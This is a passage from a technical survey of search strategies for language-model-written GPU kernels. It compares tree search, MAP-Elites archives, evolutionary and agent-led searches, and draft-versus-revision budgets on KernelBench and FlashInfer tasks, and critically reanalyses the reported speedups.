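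### Programs that are slow or wrong but promising

A program's speedup is a poor measure of how good a starting point it is. A kernel that fuses four operations and has one indexing mistake may be a single correction away from the fastest program in the tree, but its value is 0, so greedy and proportional rules will never return to it. These rules will also rarely select a correct kernel with a better design but an untuned memory layout, which may have a speedup of only 0.3.

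Gai and colleagues asked their system to beat a matrix kernel that expert engineers had hand-tuned in Triton for training a large model on an H100. The first candidate had a speedup of 0.07, about 14 times slower than the experts' kernel. Later versions reached 0.78, 0.97 and 1.15, and after 18 iterations the best reached 1.23. Each improvement addressed the bottleneck that profiling had found in the previous version. With only the reference and the first candidate in the tree, a rule that selects kernels in proportion to their speedup would have picked that candidate 7% of the time.

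Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *STARK*, designed their selection rule for such cases. STARK splits the work into three roles, all filled by Claude Sonnet 4. A planner proposes an optimisation and marks the lines to change, a coder writes the change, and a debugger repairs programs that fail. The rule is epsilon-greedy with four changes:

- The reference can have at most five direct children.
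- A program with more than three children, all of them failures, drops out of the search.
- The random share $\varepsilon$ is high, at 0.3.
- Random picks come from the leaves, the programs without any revisions yet, and these include failed programs.

The cap on the reference's children matters because few first attempts beat PyTorch. Without the cap, a greedy rule would return to the reference after every slow kernel and so become best-of-$k$. With it, STARK must continue from one of its own kernels after five attempts, even if all of them are slower than PyTorch.

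STARK assigns failed programs an infinite running time, so while any correct kernel is available, the search picks a failed one only at random. If four of ten leaves have failed, it picks one of the four on about 12% of its steps. The debugger then receives the code, the error log and the program's siblings, which share its general design and may already contain the fix. Over STARK's budget of 30 attempts, that would be three or four repairs. The second change stops the search from spending much more than that on a design that cannot work.

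The tree also determines the model's context. STARK's planner receives the selected program's earlier revisions and the two fastest kernels from elsewhere in the tree. The coder also receives revisions of the program's siblings, which do not exist in a refinement loop.

*Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) handles correctness separately from speed. When a candidate fails to compile or crashes, the model gets a limited number of attempts to repair it before it can enter the tree, so the tree contains only correct kernels. Slow kernels stay in the tree, and each node records the shortest running time found anywhere below it, which makes the search favor a slow kernel that led to a fast one. Brodsky and colleagues argue that beam search and single chains lose such kernels, because a useful path may pass through slower versions. With 50 iterations per kernel, their system beat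 eager PyTorch on 14 operations from four real models, including a softmax that ran 2.83 times as fast.

The selection formula may be too sensitive to the scale of the running times. It selects the child with the lowest value of running time minus a unitless bonus like the one in UCT. If running times are in milliseconds and are not rescaled, a bonus of about 1 will outweigh any difference between kernels that take 0.1 milliseconds, but will have little effect for kernels that take 100 milliseconds.

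Gai and colleagues leave failed programs in the tree with a penalty. A correct kernel scores the logarithm of its speedup, a wrong output scores −2, and a crash or compile error scores −3. The logarithm stops a 100-fold speedup on an easy task from dominating the tree. But the first candidate in the H100 example, with a speedup of 0.07, would have scored −2.7, which is lower than a kernel with wrong output. A failed program drops out after three failed repairs, as in STARK.

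Even with these penalties, the search can continue through many failures. On one Level 3 KernelBench task, the NetVLAD network, 43 iterations failed in a row. The first correct kernel had a speedup of 0.75, and the next two correct versions reached 2.38 and 2.79. A slow kernel led to a fast one here, but this is not strong evidence for tree search, because a greedy rule limited to the model's own programs would also have continued from the only correct kernel.

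### METR's KernelAgent

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, built a tree search for kernels in February 2025 and reported the results in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*. It wanted to know how far models could automate part of AI development, and suspected that the first KernelBench results understated the models' ability.

METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks in Levels 1 to 3, mostly because their outputs were close to zero or hardly depended on the input. It added 14 harder tasks based on recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3. Every task ran on a single H100.

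The search program, KernelAgent, runs eight attempts in parallel. When one finishes, KernelAgent starts a new attempt from either the reference or a finished attempt, sampled with odds that depend on speedup. The model may write PyTorch, Triton or CUDA, and the prompt includes documentation for the last two. Each problem gets 300 attempts, except with OpenAI's o1, which was eight times as expensive and got 40. METR did not release the code because of concerns about its spread, so the exact sampling formula is not public. *KernelBrain* (2026) compares its later system with a baseline also called "kernelagent", but that baseline uses beam search and is probably a different program.

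| Method | Average speedup over the reference |
|---|---|
| Original KernelBench answers, best across seven models | 1.05 |
| KernelAgent, best of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | 1.81 |
| KernelAgent with o3-mini-high alone | 1.81 |
| KernelAgent, best of all models | 2.01 |

These averages cannot fall below 1, because METR counts a speedup of 1 when every attempt on a problem fails or is slower than the reference. That is reasonable for a user, who can always keep the original code, but it hides failures. For example, if three tasks have best speedups of 3, 1.2 and 0.5, METR's method replaces the 0.5 with 1 and gives a geometric mean of 1.53. Without the replacement, the mean is 1.22. Du and colleagues appear to count a failed task as 0 in their averages, so their figures for AdaExplore are not comparable with METR's.

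Speedups also varied widely between problems. With the best kernel from any model, 93% of the problems ran more than 5% faster, 5.4% ran at least 6.5 times as fast, and the largest speedup was 30 times. About 80% of the best solutions used Triton or CUDA. METR's agents could not adapt FlashAttention 2 to new constraints, and METR judged that none of the agents' kernels matched the best open-source work by experts.

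METR describes the speedup as following a smooth power law in the number of attempts, and it was still rising at 200 to 300 attempts. Under a power law, each doubling of the attempts multiplies the speedup by the same factor. In a footnote, METR instead describes a straight line between the logarithm of the speedup and the number of attempts, which would be exponential growth. If that line started from a speedup of 1, going from 300 attempts to 600 would raise the speedup from 1.81 to 3.3. METR probably meant the logarithm of the number of attempts.

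KernelAgent cost up to $35, compared with about $1 in the original KernelBench experiments. Model calls were the larger expense with GPT-4o and o1, where running the kernels accounted for 27% and 2.5% of the cost, respectively. With o3-mini, optimising a task paid for itself after an average of 27 hours of computing on an H100.

METR attributes the rise from 1.05 to 1.81 mainly to scaffolding, meaning the program around the model, and to prompt tuning. But KernelAgent differed from the original experiments in several ways at once. It made hundreds of attempts, used tuned prompts that included documentation, and revised earlier solutions. METR reports no run of 300 independent attempts with the same prompts, so its results don't show how much the tree search contributed. The extra attempts alone could explain much of the gain, since Du and colleagues got a fivefold gain on Level 2 with 50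 independent attempts.

METR also trained GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best solutions from Levels 1 to 3 and tested it on the 14 new tasks. This nearly closed its gap to o3-mini, although the sample is small. The model's proposals at each step can therefore matter a lot, whichever program it starts from.

### How much the tree adds

Later experiments changed only the search method and kept the rest of the system the same. The table gives average speedups over eager PyTorch.

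| Experiment | Model and GPU | Attempts | Simpler method | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues (October 2025), one agent, Level 3 | Claude Sonnet 4, A100 | 30 | 0.87 (independent draws) | 0.89 |
| Dong and colleagues, three roles, Level 3 | Claude Sonnet 4, A100 | 30 | 1.11 (independent draws) | 1.58 |
| Gai and colleagues (June 2026), Levels 1 to 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, A100 | 60 per run | 3.65 (greedy) | 4.60 |
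| Du and colleagues (April 2026), Level 2 | GPT-5-mini, A6000 | 50 | 2.45 (single chain) | 2.63 |

In STARK, tree search alone added almost nothing to independent sampling, but it added much more when combined with the planner, coder and debugger. Dong and colleagues conclude that the search exploits the structured proposals of these three roles, which is plausible because the roles' prompts draw on the rest of the tree. However, the test seems to include only eight Level 3 tasks, since nearly all the percentages they report for that level are multiples of 12.5%. One or two tasks with large speedups could therefore produce the whole difference between 1.11 and 1.58.

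Dong and colleagues also compared greedy, epsilon-greedy, evolutionary and Monte Carlo rules, and found that epsilon-greedy did best for the same number of attempts. They allowed 30 attempts, and Fang and Wang expect UCT to spread its visits too thinly with a budget like that.

Gai and colleagues tested Monte Carlo tree search against a greedy rule on 42 KernelBench tasks. Both methods had the same profiler advice and 15 runs of 60 candidates per task. The greedy rule revised only the best program so far and restarted after repeated failures. Tree search won on 29 tasks and lost on eight, with a $p$-value of 0.004. The largest gains came on tasks where the greedy rule settled on a correct kernel with a mediocre design. On one Level 1 task, the greedy rule stopped at 2.5, while tree search reached 25.

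The 26% gain may be somewhat too high. The 29 wins and eight losses add up to 37 tasks, and the share of tasks above each speedup threshold is a multiple of 1/37, so the comparison seems to leave out five of the 42 tasks. In a separate test of profiler advice, the same system with greedy search averaged 4.00 on the 42 tasks. Against that average, the gain from tree search would be 15%. The difference may come from how the two tests handled missing tasks and extreme speedups.

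Tree search also did much worse than the greedy rule on some tasks. On one Level 2 task, it reached only 1.1, while the greedy rule reached 9.1. Gai and colleagues suggest that such tasks have a single good direction, so it is best to keep improving the leading kernel, and tree search wastes attempts on alternatives. When the number of attempts is fixed, any rule that explores leaves fewer attempts for improving the leading kernel.

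Du and colleagues' AdaExplore uses a UCT-style rule and keeps a list of common Triton mistakes in the prompt. At 50 attempts, restricting the search to a single chain cut the average speedup on Level 2 from 2.63 to 2.45. Removing the list of mistakes cut it further, to 2.23. The best simple method, a plain refinement loop with the same list, scored 2.59, only 0.04 below the full tree search.

Tree search helped more with more attempts and on larger programs. At 100 attempts on Level 2, AdaExplore reached 3.11, against 2.88 for refinement with the list of mistakes. At 50 attempts on Level 3, it reached 1.56, against 1.29 for plain refinement and 1.16 for refinement with the list. Level 3 programs are complete networks, where an early decision about structure limits all later improvements, so the ability to go back is more valuable.

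Du and colleagues see no clear sign that the gains level off by 200 attempts, but the gains do slow down. On Level 2, the average speedup rose by 0.48 between 50 and 100 attempts, and by 0.16 between 100 and 200. Their cap on each speedup hides some of the later improvement on the easiest tasks.

A search can also leave a poor design without branching, by rewriting the kernel. AdaExplore makes small revisions that patch the parent and large ones that rewrite the kernel with a different structure. In one run without branching, two large revisions raised the speedup from 0.85 to 1.91 and from 2.42 to 3.61, while the small revisions in between added at most 0.36 each. In the full system, though, removing the large revisions lowered the average speedup only from 2.63 to 2.60. Du and colleagues think this is because the branches already supply enough variety.

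## Keeping the candidates different: archives, planned ideas and evolutionary search

Branches help a tree search only if they hold different designs rather than revisions of one idea. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 therefore control which kinds of kernel the search tries and keeps, as well as selecting kernels for speed.

### Why a search that extends its best kernel stalls

A language model asked to speed up a working kernel usually returns it with a small change. According to 4o4 AI's *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)*, Stanford researchers who built a kernel search in May 2025 found that repeating this request keeps producing the same kinds of change and often ends in a local minimum, where no small change makes the kernel faster but a different design would. Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues (2026) give two causes in *KernelFoundry*. The model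 proposes variants close to its latest successes, and its proposals get worse as failed attempts fill the prompt.

The greedy rule adds to the problem because a new design has to beat a tuned one on its first attempt. Suppose one revision in ten tries a new design. While the best kernel has a speedup of 1.2, one new design in 20 might beat it immediately. Once tuning has raised the best speedup to 2.0, perhaps one in 200 will. In 100 revisions the search tries ten new designs, so the chance that at least one immediately replaces the best kernel is about 40% ($1 - 0.95^{10}$) in the early case and about 5% ($1 - 0.995^{10}$) in the later one.

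A greedy rule also drops slow kernels that would lead to fast ones. *K-Search* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of rearranging data in memory, which may not make a kernel faster until a later change lets it process several values at once.

Making the model's choice of words more random is a weak way to keep candidates different. Two kernels differ in design if they use different algorithms, fuse different operations or move data through memory differently. Kernels that differ only in variable names or the order of independent statements have the same design. For KernelBench's row-sum task, a hundred triple loops with different variable names are one design, and a kernel that first adds up the columns of the second matrix is another. Random edits rarely produce a new design. Foxabbott (2026) notes that most random changes to a GPU kernel are destructive, so a search needs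 changes that are large and still make sense.

### Choosing an idea in words first

According to The Decoder's *AI-generated CUDA kernels outperform PyTorch in several GPU-heavy machine learning benchmarks*, the Stanford group had the model first write optimisation ideas in everyday language and then write several programs for each idea. The checker ran all the programs in parallel, and only the fastest moved on to the next round.

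Ideas described in words are easy to keep different, since "fuse the two loops" and "use the Tensor Cores" are clearly distinct before any code exists. Writing several programs per idea also makes it less likely that a coding mistake rules out a good idea. If 30% of the programs for an idea work, the chance of getting at least one working program rises from 30% with one program to 76% with four.

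The group ran OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten Level 1 KernelBench tasks for five rounds each, and compared the kernels' speed with PyTorch's on an L40S. One kernel for layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread, ran 4.8 times as fast as PyTorch's. Most of the best kernels appeared in round four or five.

4o4 AI's account includes a longer run on a two-dimensional convolution, for which PyTorch takes 1.41 milliseconds.

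| Round | Change | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic kernel | 7.02 ms |
| 1 | Load unchanging data through a cache | 7.54 ms |
| 2 | Turn the convolution into a 16-bit matrix multiplication on Tensor Cores | 3.46 ms |
| 3 | Overlap memory loads with arithmetic | 3.67 ms |
| 5 | Store precomputed indices in shared memory | 1.91 ms |
| 10 | Remove divisions from the address calculation | 1.07 ms |
| 12 | Overlap memory loads with arithmetic in the inner loop | 1.01 ms |
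| 13 | Write to shared memory two values at a time | 0.795 ms |

The search continued from the changes in rounds 1 and 3 even though they made the kernel slower. Overlapping loads with arithmetic did not help in round 3 but did in round 12, after other changes had removed bigger delays. The final kernel was about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's.

The researchers helped the search reach this result by manually adding a previously generated matrix multiplication kernel in round 4. The kernel also calculates in 16-bit numbers where PyTorch uses 32-bit ones, which KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01 allows. When the task used 16-bit numbers, the group's matrix multiplication ran at only 52% of PyTorch's speed, and its version of FlashAttention ran at 9%.

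These results compare the kernels with PyTorch, not with a loop that made one change at a time using the same models and number of calls. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 415*, quotes the group as crediting strong reasoning combined with parallel exploration. The two models were much stronger than those in the first KernelBench experiments, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the search.

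### Keeping the best kernel of each kind

Planning ideas in words makes new candidates more varied, but a search that keeps only the fastest will still discard most of that variety. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, sorts candidates into a grid by a few features and keeps only the best one in each cell, called the elite. The search picks a parent from an occupied cell, has the model revise it, and finds the cell where the new kernel belongs. The new kernel goes into that cell if the cell is empty or if the kernel is faster than the current elite.

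Suppose a grid sorts kernels by whether they fuse their operations and whether they use shared memory. Six kernels arrive in this order.

| Kernel | Fused | Shared memory | Speedup | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 0.8 | Enters an empty cell |
| 2 | yes | no | 1.6 | Enters an empty cell |
| 3 | yes | no | 1.5 | Discarded, slower than kernel 2 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.6 | Enters an empty cell |
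| 5 | yes | no | 1.7 | Replaces kernel 2 |
| 6, revised from 4 | yes | yes | 2.4 | Enters an empty cell |

The grid then looks like this:

| | Separate operations | Fused operations |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory only | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Shared memory | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Kernel 4 is the slowest, but revising it led to the fastest kernel. A greedy rule would never have revised it. The grid also prevents one design from crowding out the others, because all kernels of that design compete for a single cell.

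Wiedemann and colleagues, who work at Intel, built KernelFoundry on this method. (A separate system, *Kernel Foundry* (2026), has nearly the same name and also evolves kernels.) Their grid has three features with four levels each, which makes 64 cells:

- Memory access runs from scattered reads to a combination of shared memory, registers and loading data ahead of time.
- Algorithmic structure runs from a direct translation of the PyTorch code, through fusion, to an algorithm that does fundamentally less work.
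- Coordination between threads runs from none to atomic operations, which let many threads update one number safely.

A program assigns the levels by searching the code for known patterns. This should work well for shared memory, which has its own keywords, but it probably can't reliably recognise a fundamentally better algorithm.

The scoring has another weakness. A correct kernel with speedup $s$ scores

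$$f = 0.5 + 0.5 \min\left(1, \frac{s}{2}\right)$$

with the default settings, so a kernel at 2 and a kernel at 5 both score 1. As written, the faster one would not replace the slower one in its cell. The prompt always includes the fastest kernel so far, which may make up for this.

KernelFoundry also records which moves across the grid have led to improvements and turns them into hints for the model, such as a suggestion to add shared memory. Every ten rounds, a second model rewrites the advice in the prompt based on recent results. The token temperature is only 0.3, so most of the variety comes from the grid and the changing prompts.

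Wiedemann and colleagues compared the system with OpenEvolve on 20 Level 2 tasks. OpenEvolve is an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model rewrites programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. Both systems used GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with eight candidates per round. The kernels used SYCL, an open standard for programming GPUs from different makers, and ran on Intel GPUs. The baseline was eager PyTorch.

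| Method | Rounds | Average speedup | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 10 | 1.48 | 1.20 |
| KernelFoundry | 10 | 2.06 | 1.66 |
| KernelFoundry | 20 | 2.54 | 1.83 |
| KernelFoundry without hints | 20 | 2.18 | 1.70 |
| KernelFoundry without prompt rewriting | 20 | 2.51 | 1.60 |
| OpenEvolve | 40 | 2.54 | 1.78 |
| KernelFoundry, then two rounds of parameter tuning | 40 | 2.73 | 2.12 |

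KernelFoundry was well ahead after ten rounds, but its lead after 40 is less secure. OpenEvolve had the faster kernel on 11 of the 20 tasks, though often by less than 1%. It would also have the higher average without one task, on which KernelFoundry reached 7.96 and OpenEvolve 2.02. KernelFoundry still has the higher geometric mean, which is less affected by such cases, mainly because OpenEvolve was far slower than PyTorch on two tasks.

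The ablations, which each remove one part, give modest support for the hints and the prompt rewriting. About 70% of the hints' gain in average speedup comes from one task. No ablation removes the grid itself. The comparison with OpenEvolve doesn't isolate the grid's effect either, because OpenEvolve also keeps a MAP-Elites archive, though without kernel-specific features. The table therefore supports only the set of kernel-specific additions, mainly when the number of rounds is small.

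An archive also can't supply designs that the model is unable to write. With GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, KernelFoundry found no correct kernel for seven of the 20 tasks after 40 rounds of four candidates.

### Combining kernels and reusing old ones

Unlike tree search, where every program has one parent, evolutionary search can combine several programs into a new one. It keeps a population of candidates and uses both revision of single programs and crossover, in which the model sees two or more kernels and writes one that combines their strengths. If one kernel fuses the operations but reads memory badly, and another reads memory well without fusing, crossover can combine the fusion and the better memory access in one step.

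Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, applied this to all 250 KernelBench tasks in February 2025. They work at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. Their system has four stages:

1. A model rewrites the PyTorch program as a plain function, with the network's weights as explicit inputs.
2. It translates the function into a correct CUDA kernel, with error messages as feedback.
3. An evolutionary search speeds the kernel up over ten generations of four candidates.
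4. Finished kernels go into an archive, from which the system retrieves those written for similar tasks and shows them to the model.

In the third stage, the four candidates come from a mixture of o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The prompt suggests a randomly chosen strategy, such as a different block size, and some prompts ask for crossover. The model also sees up to five earlier correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, so that it can work out what made the later ones faster. The system alternates between writing whole new kernels and making small edits. The edits improved the result on only some tasks, and Lange and colleagues conclude that the best mix of new ideas and local improvement depends on the task.

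On an H100, 186 of the 250 final kernels were at least as fast as eager PyTorch, and the median speedup over all tasks was 1.34. Sakana later withdrew some of its speed claims, so these figures are probably too high. The evolutionary stage improved running times by 34% on average over the translated kernels. Because this stage made 40 further attempts and the comparison had none, the 34% includes the effects of both the extra attempts and the evolutionary method.

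Retrieving stored kernels from the archive also led to correct kernels for six of 15 operations that the system had previously failed to translate, although some of those might have succeeded on another try without it. Dong, Modi and colleagues (2026), who built a kernel-writing system with a memory at NVIDIA and Berkeley, argue that agents without a way to pool lessons from earlier attempts sample in a biased way and end with worse kernels.

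Wiedemann and colleagues timed KernelFoundry's kernels and Sakana's published kernels on an NVIDIA A6000. KernelFoundry's average speedup was 1.24 on 20 Level 1 tasks and 2.10 on 20 Level 2 tasks, compared with 1.01 and 1.61 for Sakana. KernelFoundry used only o3-mini, while Sakana used several models. But KernelFoundry generated 160 kernels per task, four times as many as Sakana's evolutionary stage, so its grid may not account for all of the difference.

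KernelFoundry also had the advantage of tuning for the card used in the test, while Sakana's kernels came from a search on an H100. Elsewhere in the paper, Wiedemann and colleagues report that 70% of the kernels their system optimised for an Intel laptop GPU ran faster there than the ones it had optimised for a desktop card. The average speedup over all the tasks was a factor of 1.54. The gap over Sakana therefore can't be credited to the grid.

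### Separate populations

A search can also preserve variety by splitting its population into islands, groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange candidates. This keeps one strong kernel from taking over the whole search at once. OpenEvolve uses both islands and a MAP-Elites archive, and *Kernel-Smith* (2026) adapts OpenEvolve to kernels by adding detailed execution feedback at every step.

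*The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Baidu system that puts more effort into the starting population. Several agents with different instructions first write a pool of solutions, and the system groups similar ones and assigns the groups to islands. As the programs evolve, it measures how varied each island is and adjusts how strongly it favours the fastest candidates. If an island's programs become too alike, for example, the search can use more of its attempts on slower ones.

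Li and colleagues compared FM Agent with OpenEvolve on selected Level 3 tasks from KernelBench, using Gemini 2.5 Pro for both. They tightened the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 and used an A100. FM Agent's kernels were between 2.08 and 20.77 times as fast as torch.compile, and consistently faster than OpenEvolve's. They were also faster than published kernels from the AI CUDA Engineer and from CUDA-L1, a model trained to write kernels.

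FM Agent and OpenEvolve used the same model, so a better model can't explain FM Agent's advantage. Both systems use islands, but they differ in their starting populations, sampling and feedback, any of which could have contributed. The result therefore shows that one way of organising a varied search beat another on these tasks, but not how much variety itself helps.

### Letting the model plan the search

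Archives and islands follow fixed rules that know nothing about why a kernel is fast. In K-Search, Cao and colleagues at Berkeley let the model decide where to look next. The search tree contains finished kernels and also ideas nobody has tried yet, such as "process the heads together". Each idea is attached to the kernel it would change and has a priority between 0 and 1, which the model sets. One cycle has three steps:

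1. The search takes the idea with the highest priority.
2. The model writes programs for that idea until seven in a row bring no improvement, and keeps the best one.
3. The model reviews the results and edits the tree. It can add ideas, change priorities and delete ideas that no longer look promising.

Giving each idea at least seven attempts, like the Stanford group's several programs per idea, keeps a compile error from counting against the idea itself. The third step adjusts the plan based on evidence.

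Cao and colleagues trace this on a kernel for the attention variant in DeepSeek-V3. The model started with three ideas: process the attention heads together, split the stored sequence among thread blocks, or process each head separately. It tried the first idea, and when that worked, it lowered the priority of the third and deleted it by evaluation 34. At evaluation 42 it stopped treating the second idea as a separate starting point. Instead, it added a version that needed less work below the successful branch, to build on a kernel that already processed the heads together. The search found its best kernel at evaluation 102.

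The main test used four kernels from FlashInfer, a library of hand-tuned kernels for running language models. K-Search, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, another evolutionary system, all used Gemini 3 Pro and started from the same programs. Each ran three times per kernel, with 120 evaluations per run. Scores are percentages of FlashInfer's speed.

| Kernel | K-Search | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
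| Attention with shared keys and values, one token at a time | 76.0 | 44.2 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 attention, one token at a time | 47.1 | 39.9 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 attention, whole prompt | 57.4 | 19.5 | 11.3 |
| Mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many subnetworks | 44.1 | 3.1 | 27.9 |
| Average | 56.1 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

K-Search's average is 2.1 times OpenEvolve's, or 1.7 times without the mixture-of-experts kernel, on which OpenEvolve made little progress. K-Search's kernels still rarely beat the experts' versions.

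All three systems used the same model and the same number of evaluations, so a better model or more kernel tests can't explain the gap. But K-Search makes additional model calls to update its plan, and the budget doesn't count them. The comparison also replaces the whole search program at once, so the benefit could come from the priorities, the repeated attempts at each idea, or both. Testing a version with fixed priorities would have separated the two effects.

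A search that returns only one kernel can lose designs that work better on some workloads. On the first kernel in the table, K-Search's version did worse than the competing versions on 20 of the test workloads, all with small batches. It splits each sequence among several thread blocks, which helps with large batches, while the competing versions use a simpler design that avoids the overhead of coordinating blocks. A program that kept both designs and chose between them by batch size could be faster than either.

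K-Search also produced the fastest known kernel at the time for a step in protein structure prediction, at 1,030 microseconds on an H100. The best entry on a public leaderboard took 1,074 microseconds. K-Search used 300 evaluations, while an earlier system that combined evolution with reinforcement learning used 25,600 to reach 1,161 microseconds. But the earlier system ran on GPT-OSS-20B, and K-Search used GPT-5.2 and then Gemini 3 Pro. This is weak evidence for planning, because the far stronger models could explain much of the reduction in evaluations.

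### One lineage with a supervisor

Chen, Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA go further in *AVO* (2026) and hand the whole search to a coding agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent can read documentation and all its earlier kernels, edit code, run the checker and decide what to try next. A new version enters the official record only if it is correct and at least as fast as the best one so far.

This rule resembles the greedy one that stalls, but it doesn't interrupt a change that needs several steps, because the agent can work through many slow or broken programs before it submits a version. A supervising mechanism also detects long periods without progress or repeated failed edits, then reviews the whole run and suggests several new directions.

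The agent spent seven days optimising attention for the B200, a data-centre GPU from the generation after the H100. It tried more than 500 directions and recorded 40 versions. Chen and colleagues compared the resulting kernel with NVIDIA's own library, cuDNN, and with FlashAttention-4, each of which had taken experts months. For causal attention, in which each word can use only the words before it, the kernel was 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. For non-causal attention, the differences on shorter sequences were within measurement noise.

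These gains are small compared with the speedups on KernelBench, but the baselines are much harder to beat. The gains also hold for shapes not used in the search. Across 80 combinations of batch size, sequence length and masking, the kernel beat cuDNN on 68 and FlashAttention-4 on 74.

Progress came in jumps separated by long flat stretches. The largest single gain, 8.1% on non-causal attention, came in version 20. Earlier versions skipped a correction when a check showed it was unnecessary, which saved arithmetic but made the threads of a warp wait for one another. The agent removed the check and always calculated the correction, because the waiting took longer than the extra arithmetic.

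Chen and colleagues then switched off parts of the system and reran the search for 24 hours on two other kernels. The table gives running times, so lower is better.

| Version | Attention, one token at a time (H100) | Mixture of experts (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 18.39 µs | 327.16 µs |
| Without the supervisor | 34.57 µs | 484.01 µs |
| Without the documentation and example kernels | 18.84 µs | 373.69 µs |

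When the agent stalled, it would fix one compile error only to expose another, or alternate between a fast wrong kernel and a slow correct one. The supervisor made the final kernels 1.9 and 1.5 times as fast as without it, given the same model, tools and time limit. This is the most direct evidence from any of these systems that redirecting a stalled search helps, though Chen and colleagues report one running time per condition and don't show how much it varies across repeated runs.

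Chen and colleagues also compared AVO with K-Search, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on three FlashInfer tasks, giving each system about 11 hours per task. AVO's kernels were 22% to 39% better than those of K-Search, which came second. They attribute the gain to the agent's freedom to run its own search, but they don't state which model the other systems used. AVO used Claude Opus 4.6, while K-Search's own experiments used Gemini 3 Pro. If the models also differed in this comparison, they could account for part of the gain.

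In a last experiment, eight searches ran side by side for 32 hours, either in isolation or exchanging kernels every four hours. Depending on the task, the best kernel from the exchanging searches was 4.0% to 12.6% faster than the best from the isolated ones. Both groups used the same model and GPU time, so neither explains the difference, but the test covered only three tasks.

On the attention kernel from the ablation, letting the eight searches exchange kernels cut the run time from 15.54 to 14.65 microseconds. The single 24-hour search had reached 18.39 microseconds. If the set-ups are comparable, the reduction from running eight searches for a little longer was about three times the reduction from sharing.

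## Dividing a fixed budget between new attempts and revisions

Eight searches running in parallel have eight separate starting points, and each revises its own kernels many times. The same total GPU time could instead go to a single search with a chain of revisions eight times as long, or entirely to new drafts. Suppose the budget allows $N$ kernels, divided among $w$ independent starts (the breadth) with $d$ turns each (the depth), so that $w \times d = N$. With 128 kernels, the model can write 128 drafts and revise none of them, or write 16 and revise each one seven times.

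*SETS* (2025) states the general problem as an optimisation. Let $\theta$ be a method's settings (here breadth and depth), $M(\theta)$ its score and $H(\theta)$ its average cost per task. The best settings for a budget $C$ are

$$\theta^*(C) = \arg\max_{\theta} M(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(\theta) \le C$$

A fair comparison of two methods therefore gives each its own best settings at the same cost.

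### When revising beats starting again

The best split depends on how often a first draft has a design worth revising, and on how much feedback raises the chance that the next turn succeeds. A simple model includes both. Suppose a share $q$ of first drafts have a workable design, and no revision can rescue the others. A first draft with a workable design succeeds immediately with probability $a$, and each revision of it succeeds with probability $b$. One start with $d$ turns then succeeds with probability

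$$s_d = q\left(1-(1-a)(1-b)^{d-1}\right)$$

and at least one of $w$ starts succeeds with probability $1-(1-s_d)^w$. The table uses invented values, with 16 kernels per task and $a = 5\%$.

| Workable designs ($q$) | Success per revision ($b$) | 16 starts, 1 turn | 4 starts, 4 turns | 2 starts, 8 turns | 1 start, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 15% | 14% | 13% | 11% |
| 20% | 20% | 15% | 35% | 29% | 19% |
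| 95% | 20% | 54% | 93% | 94% | 92% |

In the top row, feedback has no effect, so a revision is as likely to succeed as a first draft with the same design. Fresh drafts are then always at least as good as any other split, because each one gets a new design while a chain keeps its first. If feedback raises the chance to 20%, four chains of four turns more than double the success rate. A single long chain does much worse, because its design is unworkable four times in five. When nearly every design works, any split with several turns does well.

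With ten calls on KernelBench Level 2, DeepSeek-V3 solved more tasks through fresh draws than through revisions, which resembles the top row. Real kernels are more complicated than this simplified model, because a revision can break a working program and a thorough rewrite can replace a bad design.

### Why equal calls are not equal costs

A revision prompt contains earlier code and results, so it grows with each turn. If the task description takes 2,000 tokens and each turn adds another 2,000, a chain of eight turns processes 72,000 prompt tokens, while eight fresh drafts process 16,000. The prompt grows much faster if it also keeps long reasoning. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) found that keeping every chain of thought filled the prompt with 50,000 to 100,000 tokens within a few turns. Its method discards the old reasoning and keeps each kernel, its result and the model's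 short summary of its changes.

In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Triton kernels in chains of up to three turns, then let it continue past three. Keeping the whole history in the prompt helped at first, but long chains approached the 32,768-token limit. Results kept improving when they stored the history outside the prompt and showed the model only its four best earlier turns.

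On Level 2 of KernelBench, Liu and colleagues found that the share of kernels with a speedup of at least 1.2 over eager PyTorch rose from 25.6% after three turns to 31.6% at the end of longer chains. The share reached 47.8% when they took the best kernel from any turn of a chain, but some of that increase comes from keeping the best of many attempts. Liu and colleagues report no comparison with the same number of fresh drafts, so it is unclear whether the longer chains were the best use of the extra calls.

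Chains also take more time. If writing and testing one kernel takes three minutes, 128 fresh drafts can finish in three minutes on enough machines, but 16 chains of eight turns need at least 24 minutes. A team with spare GPUs and a deadline might choose fresh drafts even if revisions would give faster kernels. Many systems combine the two. The one in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, for example, draws 16 candidates per turn and allows up to five refinement turns.

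### Kevin: 128 kernels divided three ways

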